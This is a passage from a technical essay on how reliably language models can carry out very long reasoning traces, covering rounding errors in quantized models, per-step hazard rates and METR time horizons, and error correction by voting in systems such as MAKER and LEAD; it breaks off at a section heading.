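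In many of its wrong answers, the small model had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it. This happened in 19 of its 72 errors in bfloat16 and 139 of its 265 errors with 3-bit AWQ, so it accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors with AWQ. GPT-5 classified the errors, using a prompt that Lotfi and colleagues had refined until its classifications agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time.

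To find out why, they compared the next-token probabilities of the original and quantized models on identical text. The probabilities barely differed on mathematical symbols and differed most on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. These words tend to appear where the original model is already uncertain, so a small disturbance is enough to change which token is chosen.

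Lotfi and colleagues then made 50 such words less likely during generation. This shortened traces by 12% to 23% on average and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. With 3-bit AWQ, it eliminated up to 58% of the errors in which the model abandoned a correct solution. Penalizing random words made no consistent difference. So the models lost some accuracy because they didn't stop in time, though many errors remained that better stopping would not fix.

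Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, reduced the weights of Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to as few as two bits each. The damage depended on the model and the task. The larger model remained close to its original accuracy on school mathematics. On common-sense questions, it finished its traces normally but made more mistakes. On harder tasks, the 2-bit models often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, sometimes before finding any answer and sometimes after.

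Alimaskina and colleagues raised the token limit from 4,000 to 32,000 on graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter model became more accurate in FP16. The 2-bit version used many more tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. The universality theorems rely on long traces to do what a single pass cannot, and in this test low precision took away most of the benefit of a longer trace.

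The researchers also used software to detect loops. When it found one, it either took an answer from earlier in the trace or passed the question to the more precise FP16 model. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. The FP16 model answered some of the questions, so the gain does not show what the 2-bit model could do alone. For the larger model, loop detection together with a short plan written in FP16 raised accuracy from 65.0% to 87.2%.

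### How tokens discard rounding errors

At the end of each pass, the model reduces thousands of numbers to the choice of one token. If rounding changes the probabilities slightly but the same token still ranks highest, the text is the same as it would have been without rounding. Digital circuits use the same principle when they restore a slightly distorted voltage to a clean 0 or 1. The correcting networks in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction also remove small errors this way, but between layers rather than between tokens.

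The reset is not quite complete, because software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and these contain rounding errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the error in each attention layer into new rounding, errors from earlier layers and errors from the cache. However, a cached key or value can only affect its own layer and the layers above it, so an error carried through the cache passes through no more layers than the model has, however long the trace becomes.

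The reset fails when rounding changes which token scores highest. A change from "know" to "have" may not matter, but if a digit in a running total changes, the model must detect the error to recover.

In latent reasoning, as *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines it, a model passes a continuous vector from one step to the next instead of writing a token each time. The survey estimates that a token carries about 15 bits of information, while a vector of 2,560 FP16 numbers has room for 40,960. The vector lets the model keep much more of its intermediate work, but it also carries rounding errors into the next step.

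Whether these errors build up depends on what each step does to them. If every step shrinks existing errors by 10% and adds a new one of at most 0.001, the total never exceeds 0.01. If every step instead enlarges existing errors by 10%, a single error of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps. A latent reasoner could therefore remain stable without tokens, but its steps would have to shrink errors or correct them in some other way.

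The closest evidence comes from models that carry a continuous state alongside the tokens they write. In Qwen3.8-27B, some layers replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size array of numbers, which the model updates at every token. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) stored this array at lower precision after each update. The average in the table below covers seven benchmarks.

| Stored state | Average accuracy | AIME 2026 | MATH-500 |
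|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 97.6% |
| 8-bit integers | 71.9% | 78.5% | 97.0% |
| 6-bit integers | 45.0% | 34.0% | 87.4% |
| 4-bit integers | 12.7% | 0% | 34.0% |

The damage followed the pattern expected from errors that persist. Each update keeps part of the old table, including its error, and adds a new rounding error. Across 2,304 separate parts of the state, those that retained information longer accumulated larger errors. By comparison, storing weights, activations and an ordinary cache in eight bits did little harm to the models that Lotfi and colleagues tested. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that errors do more damage in a state that the model keeps rewriting.

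Yao and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by giving more bits to the parts that retain information for a long time and adjusting the scales of rows and columns. Average accuracy returned to 80.6% with about six bits per number. A continuous state therefore does not need 32 bits everywhere, as long as it stores the information that has to last with enough precision.

A purely latent system whose only memory is a vector of fixed size and precision is a finite automaton, like a model with a fixed window and no outside storage. Even perfect control of rounding errors would not make it universal.

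## How far can a trace run when each step can fail?

A model can produce wrong tokens through rounding, but also by misreading its context, miscalculating or randomly drawing an unlikely token. A longer trace gives it more chances to make such errors.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and nothing ever repairs an error. A run of N steps is then fully correct with probability p^N. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^N = s and taking logarithms gives

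N = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, that is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model could average only about one error per 1.4 million steps. For a 99% chance, it could average only about one per 100 million steps. The erasing machine takes 501,501 steps on 1,000 symbols, and a model with 99.99% accuracy per step would simulate that run without an error about twice in 10²² attempts.

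Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this kind of argument in March 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it.) The argument's strength depends on what counts as a step. If every token is a step, a model that gets 99.9% of tokens right writes a flawless 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. But several tokens may work equally well in the same place, as "know" and "have" did in the rounding example, so p should count only the errors that spoil the result.

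Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model with 98.92% accuracy per step has a horizon of 64 steps, and one with 99.46% has a horizon of 128. On a test of single steps, that improvement would look negligible. The horizon can therefore keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy shrink. However, the formula gives no reason to expect that developers can keep halving the error rate.

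Both arguments assume that every step has some chance of error. But a model that always takes the most probable token gives the same answer whenever it is given the same context, so its reliability depends on how many different contexts a run can produce. In Schuurmans's 2023 system, for example, the model passed a test of every case it could encounter, so it makes no errors in runs of any length as long as its outputs stay deterministic. If it had failed one test, every run that reached that case would have gone wrong there. The success rate would not follow the p^N curve in either case.

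### A long task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "cloud" is 46 and "tiger" is −51, the correct answers are 46 and then −5. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any working.

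The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models lasted longer. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it got no more than about 95.5% of turns right.

Part of the gap arises because the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a look-up. But the models handled look-ups and additions almost perfectly over long runs when they did each separately. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they had to do everything at once. The models struggled to keep a changing value up to date while also retrieving information, which is what simulating a Turing machine requires.

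Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was completely correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length had some effect. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, remained almost perfect. But accuracy fell for all the models, including these three, as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

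Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a list full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models still showed the effect.

After the first error in a run, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely, even if the run might otherwise have recovered. It cannot shorten the horizon length as defined above, because a run that is still fully correct contains no errors for the model to imitate.

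### What thinking changes

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out working before each answer, did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly. The software also removed their earlier working from the context, and their new working did not refer back to previous answers.

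The Gemma 3 models, which are not thinking models, still became less accurate after a history of errors when asked to think step by step. Telling them to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits the running-sum task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But if that total is wrong, the model can't correct it from the shorter history.

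Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking, no model managed more than six words. The table gives the results with thinking and the error rates they would imply if the simple formula held.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
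| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers also acknowledge that a shallow circuit can add a list of numbers in parallel, so a future model might pass the test without going through the steps. They therefore repeated it with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which constant-depth circuits probably cannot do in general. Without chain of thought, the models could not multiply even two matrices, while thinking again let them complete substantially longer chains.

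Self-conditioning is harder to measure in ordinary agent work, where a step may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated or built on their own mistakes. They found something similar to self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat an action because it does not know what else to try.

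Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is hard to interpret for the same reason. Wang and colleagues, in their study of failed agent runs, cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have made the next more likely, or the code may have been difficult to edit all along. A comparison of repeated runs with the same model and task controls better for difficulty. In that comparison, one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also depart from it.

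### From a fixed error rate to a hazard rate

A more general model lets the chance of failure change during the run. The hazard rate at step t, written λ_t, is the probability of failing at that step given that the run has not failed before. The probability of surviving N steps is

(1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N).

If every hazard equals 1 − p, this is p^N again.

An agent's success rate at one length is not enough to predict its success rate at another. Suppose one agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, while another's chance of failing rises steadily from almost zero to 2% over the first 100 steps. About 37% of runs survive 100 steps in both cases. If these trends continue, about 37% of the first agent's surviving runs will last another 100 steps, but only about 5% of the second agent's will.

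A universal machine has to handle computations of every length, so its chance of success must not shrink towards zero as N grows. The hazards must therefore add up to a finite total. If they were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all runs would never fail. If the hazard is constant, however small, or falls only in proportion to 1/t, almost every run eventually fails.

If the software samples from a fixed model's whole vocabulary, wrong tokens keep at least a certain minimum probability at every step because the model's scores are bounded. The error rate per step therefore cannot fall toward zero as the trace grows, and a fully correct run becomes ever less likely unless the system repairs some of the errors.

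### Runs that can recover

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of repair with a model in which a run is always in one of three states. A clean run contains no active error. A contaminated run contains an error that has not yet ruined the task. A failed run cannot recover. At each step, these changes can happen:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q = 0.03.
- A contaminated run fails with probability b = 0.05.
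- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r.

Otherwise the run stays in its current state. If C and X are the probabilities of being clean and contaminated, the next step turns them into

- new C = (1 − q) × C + r × X
- new X = q × C + (1 − r − b) × X

We get the results below by starting from C = 1 and X = 0 and repeating the calculation 100 times. "Surviving" includes both clean and contaminated runs.

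| Recovery rate r | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 8% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 64% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row, but raising the recovery rate r from 0 to 0.25 increases survival almost sixfold. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b / (r + b). With r = 0.25, that is 0.05 / 0.30, or one in six. Fatal errors therefore occur in a clean run at a rate of roughly 0.03 / 6, or 0.5% per step, instead of 3%.

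With recovery, half of all runs survive for about 153 steps, up from about 44. Only about 1% survive 1,000 steps, because fatal errors still occur at a nearly constant rate. In this model, self-conditioning would appear as a lower r or a higher b, since a contaminated run has the language model's own mistake in its context.

The parameters are illustrative. Wang and colleagues did not measure them, but their failed runs show how recovery fails. Most of these runs contained evidence of the error, but no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 95 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

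Noticing a problem was not enough to fix it either. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind the previous one, so the same problem returned in another form.

These figures suggest that a useful recovery mechanism must find the error, use the evidence against it and correct the stored information that later steps rely on. They do not give an overall recovery rate, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes any run that corrected its error and succeeded.

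### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks often have no natural step count. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long skilled humans take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months.

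In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that a constant hazard could explain why success falls with task length. The agent would have the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length would square the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

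The proposal predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close enough given the uncertainty. Human results fitted less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

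Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. If T is the 50% horizon, the curve gives the success rate on a task of length t as

2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazards throughout, but k had barely changed.

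The value of k strongly affects predictions far from the 50% point. These are the results for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 22% |

A falling hazard therefore raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The hazard does not fall fast enough to make runs of unlimited length reliable, because for any k above zero the success rate still approaches zero as t grows.

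The last 99% figure is absurd as a task length, which shows that a curve fitted to ordinary tasks reveals little about very high reliability. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report them because reliable estimates would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

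An agent's measured hazard can fall even if the agent doesn't become more dependable as it works, as Ord had already explained in 2025. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half a half-life of three hours. The agent succeeds on 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would give 21% for the two-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall because the runs that survive the first hour are mostly on the easier kind of task.

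OpenAI's measurements of its own research work show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant hazard would predict only 21% for them. In March, the two rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks.

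Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Given this variation, we would expect success to decline slowly even if each type of task had its own constant hazard.

### What the latest time horizons measure

The longest horizons now exceed what METR's older tests can measure well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, when it added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

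METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers but did worse when success required judgement. For example, models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

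A horizon in hours cannot be converted into a number of steps. METR uses human time to measure how demanding a task is, not how long an agent runs. It does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or model calls could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem. The erasing machine's half-million steps also depend on one another, but each is trivial.

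The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat range is also evidence against a constant hazard per human minute, which would make a 30-minute task much harder than a 2-minute one.

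The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

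The November 2026 blog post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI's data support this concern, since its agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and need less background knowledge. However, comparing METR's tasks with real ones does not isolate the effect of length, because real tasks are often longer, less clearly specified and harder to score.

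### Coin tosses or split outcomes?

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task, or that it always completes half of these tasks and never completes the rest. METR reports something in between for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

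METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks and fail all six times on another 1.6%. GPT-5's results were very different, so its failures depended much more on the task than on bad luck during a run.

Errors can also be concentrated in some runs of the same task. Suppose 90% of runs never go wrong, while in the other 10% the model makes an error at one step in ten. Over all runs, 1% of steps are wrong, so a researcher who pools the steps would estimate p at 0.99 and predict that 37% of 100-step runs are fully correct, when in fact 90% are. Dependence between errors can also make the prediction too high. If every 100-step run contained exactly one error, in a random place, the average accuracy would again be 99%, but no run would be fully correct.

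The vending machine agents behaved somewhat like the first example, since every model had some runs that derailed. The three-state model also produces this pattern when contaminated runs rarely recover. To predict how long an agent can run, researchers therefore need complete runs, preferably several per task, as well as its average step accuracy.

The split also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose an agent tries each task ten times and someone can recognize a correct result. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would complete 99.9% of tasks. With GPT-5's results, it would complete only about two-thirds of all tasks, because further attempts would help mainly with those on which it sometimes succeeded.

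## Can error correction make a trace reliable at any length?

Long before language models existed, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, examined whether a machine can be more reliable than its parts. The lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, illustrate the problem with a memory unit that stores one bit by copying it again and again. If each copy flips the bit with probability ε, the chance that the bit is still right after s copies is

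1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^s / 2.

Suppose a trace copies a bit repeatedly, each time from the previous copy, with a 1% chance of flipping it. The chance that the bit is correct is 91% after ten copies, 57% after 100, and about 50% after 500, which is the same as guessing.

Von Neumann's remedy is a majority gate, which reads three copies of a signal and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the gate itself fails with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

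ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If gates fail 1% of the time, one round of voting turns an error rate of 5% into 1.7%, and a second turns that into 1.1%. The rate then stays near 1.03% however many rounds follow. Voting works only if the gate failure rate, ε, is below 1/6. Above that threshold, repeated voting drives the error rate towards 50%.

Keeping the three inputs independent requires three separate copies of everything that produced them, so each additional layer triples the number of parts. A network 20 layers deep would need about 3.5 billion times as many parts. Von Neumann's proof for arbitrary networks also has a stricter threshold, requiring gates to fail less than 0.73% of the time. He called this construction impractical and developed multiplexing, which needs fewer parts. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires and regularly restores the majority in every bundle. According to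 *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986), the number of parts multiplexing needs is proportional to n log n, where n is the number that would be enough if they never failed.

### Why a finite noisy machine forgets

The redundancy has to keep growing as the computation gets longer. If noise can move a finite machine from any state to any other, the machine eventually loses the information about its input, whatever error correction it uses.

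To see why, suppose the machine has n bits of memory, and at every step each bit has a probability of 2ε of being replaced by a fair coin toss. With probability (2ε)^n, this happens to all the bits at once, and nothing about the past survives. The chance that any information lasts t steps is therefore at most

(1 − (2ε)^n)^t.

For one bit, this is the factor in von Neumann's formula. At ε = 0.01, a total loss happens on average every 50 steps with one bit of memory, about every 10^17 steps with ten bits and about every 10^170 steps with 100. So a finite machine can't keep information forever, but good error correction could in principle preserve it for a time that grows exponentially with the machine's size.

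Poor error correction loses the stored information much sooner. Gács describes a row of cells that all store the same bit, where each cell repeatedly takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours. This repairs a single wrong cell, but two adjacent wrong cells form a majority and stay wrong. Gács expects such a row to lose its content after about 1/p² steps, where p is the error rate, however long the row is. With 1% errors, that is about 10,000 steps. His own design groups cells into blocks, blocks into larger blocks and so on, and continually repairs this organization as well as the data. Longer computations need more levels of blocks.

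A language model with a fixed window is also a finite noisy machine if the software samples from the whole vocabulary, because any text then has some chance of replacing the window's contents. Even if the software always keeps the prompt in the window, the run eventually loses its intermediate results. The argument does not apply to a model that always takes the most probable token on hardware that never errs, or to results that software stores reliably elsewhere. It also does not rule out runs that halt with the right answer before the noise destroys it.

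### A million steps without an error

Language models make errors far more often than ordinary software, so a practical design can leave storage and vote counting to the software. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system designed this way for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In the puzzle, disks of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, and the solver has to move them all to the third, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves.

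Single models had done badly on this puzzle. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues recount, Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models that usually solved it with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). With more disks, the success rate fell to zero. Supplying a strategy in the prompt hardly helped, although the models could write a short program that printed the whole solution. This suggests that they knew how to solve the puzzle but could not carry out the moves reliably.

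MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. For each move, the system did the following:

1. The software called the model with the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position.
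2. The software discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and called the model again.
3. It collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning position to the next call.

The model's input therefore never included the growing record of the run, and its error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks rose. With short answers, it made about one error per 1,000 steps. Without voting, a run of this length would contain about 1,000 errors.

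Discarding long or badly formatted answers mattered because errors at the same step tended to occur together. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model had become stuck in circular reasoning. If errors at a given step were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong at only one or two steps in the whole run. They were both wrong much more often when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting.

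In *LEAD*, a more recent paper, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on Towers of Hanoi. They had it make one move per call and sampled 25 answers for every step of puzzles with up to 12 disks. It was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step, so voting would work for it too. Neither paper tested the frontier models of late 2026, which may well make fewer errors.

### How many votes does a long run need?

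Meyerson and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. Suppose the first answer to lead by three votes wins, and the right answer wins by five votes to two. A sequence of votes with this result has probability p⁵(1 − p)². Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by five to two, which has probability p²(1 − p)⁵. A five-to-two win for the right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as a five-to-two win for the wrong one.

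For a required lead of k, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))^k for every such pair of sequences, because the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead. The vote therefore picks the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

For a 95% chance of no errors in a million steps, the probability of an error at each step must be at most about one in 19.5 million. At p = 0.99, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 99. Since 99³ is about 970,000 and 99⁴ is about 96 million, a lead of four is enough. At p = 0.9, the ratio is only 9, so a lead of eight is needed.

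| Accuracy per vote | Lead needed for 95% success over a million steps | Average votes per step | Steps at 50% success with this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 | 691 million |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 67 million |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 30 million |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 17 million |

The accuracy in the first row is close to GPT-4.1 mini's. A lead of two would have given MAKER only about a 35% chance of a perfect run, while a lead of three gave it about 99.9%.

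The last column shows that voting with a fixed lead only postpones failure. At 99% accuracy and a lead of four, a run has a 50% chance of containing an error after about 67 million steps. At this accuracy, each additional vote in the lead multiplies that number of steps by 99, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. A trillion steps would need a lead of seven.

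The software could also raise the required lead during the run. Suppose it requires a lead of four votes for the first million steps and one more vote each time the run becomes ten times longer. Each new stretch has about ten times as many steps as the one before, but an error at each step is 99 times less likely. The expected number of errors over an endless run is about 0.011, so the run has about a 99% chance of containing no errors. Under the formula's assumptions, error correction can therefore make a trace reliable at any length, as long as the number of votes per step keeps growing.

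Von Neumann showed that a machine that carries each signal on a single wire cannot be more reliable than its last gate. MAKER avoids this limit because ordinary software counts the votes and stores the position. The calculation treats both operations as perfect.

It also matters that each vote covers a single step. At 99% accuracy per step, only about one call in 23,000 would get all 1,000 steps of a block right, so voting on blocks of this length would require a huge number of calls before a correct answer gained a lead.

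### Steps where the majority is wrong

The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins only 23% of votes when a lead of three is required and 2% when a lead of ten is required, so more voting makes the result worse. One such step in a million-step run has almost no effect on average accuracy but causes nearly every run to fail.

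Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the solver must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included the strategy, and the models had to make one move per call. The models were almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few.

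The table shows how often the models solved the whole puzzle. LEAD is the researchers' own method.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per step | Voting, lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
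| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always failed at 15 checkers and nearly always succeeded at 16, so length cannot explain the failures. A few difficult positions decided the outcome. The typical error was miscounting a long row of identical letters. When writing out the new board, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Towers of Hanoi is easier to write down because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

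LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) first collects several independent answers for the next step, normally as many as there are checkers of each colour, and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight steps at a time, once from the current position and once from the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made and repeats the process until one answer for the next step leads by three.

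The method helps because the difficulty of a step can depend on where the model starts. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. MAKER gives each call as little context as possible, which in this puzzle removes information that would have prevented the error.

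LEAD uses many tokens and can still fail. On the 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD and 1.5 million with simple voting. At 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in every initial vote, and LEAD would have accepted it. The researchers therefore increased the number of initial votes to 70, which brought the total to 43.5 million tokens for 323 moves. More votes from the same model would not expose an error it made every time. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so votes from several models might help.

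### What the puzzles make easy

Both puzzles come with a correct plan in the prompt. If that plan contained a mistake, every model call would follow it, and the software would treat their agreement as evidence that the answer was correct. In most long tasks, the system also has to find the plan. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, with some model calls proposing ways to split the problem and others voting on the proposals. It is much less clear how to vote on a research strategy, where even the best available choice may be wrong.

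The puzzle's state is also small. Twenty numbers and their pegs contain everything the next call needs, and the software can compare two answers character by character. In a large programming project, each call might need thousands of lines of code, and two correct solutions could differ on every line. Votes for them could be counted together only if another program or model recognized the solutions as equivalent, and that judge would introduce errors of its own.

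In MAKER, an error that wins the vote is permanent, because the next call receives the wrong position and has no earlier record to check it against. Voting therefore lowers the rate of new errors but does not raise the recovery rate in the earlier three-state model.

### Replacing votes with an exact check

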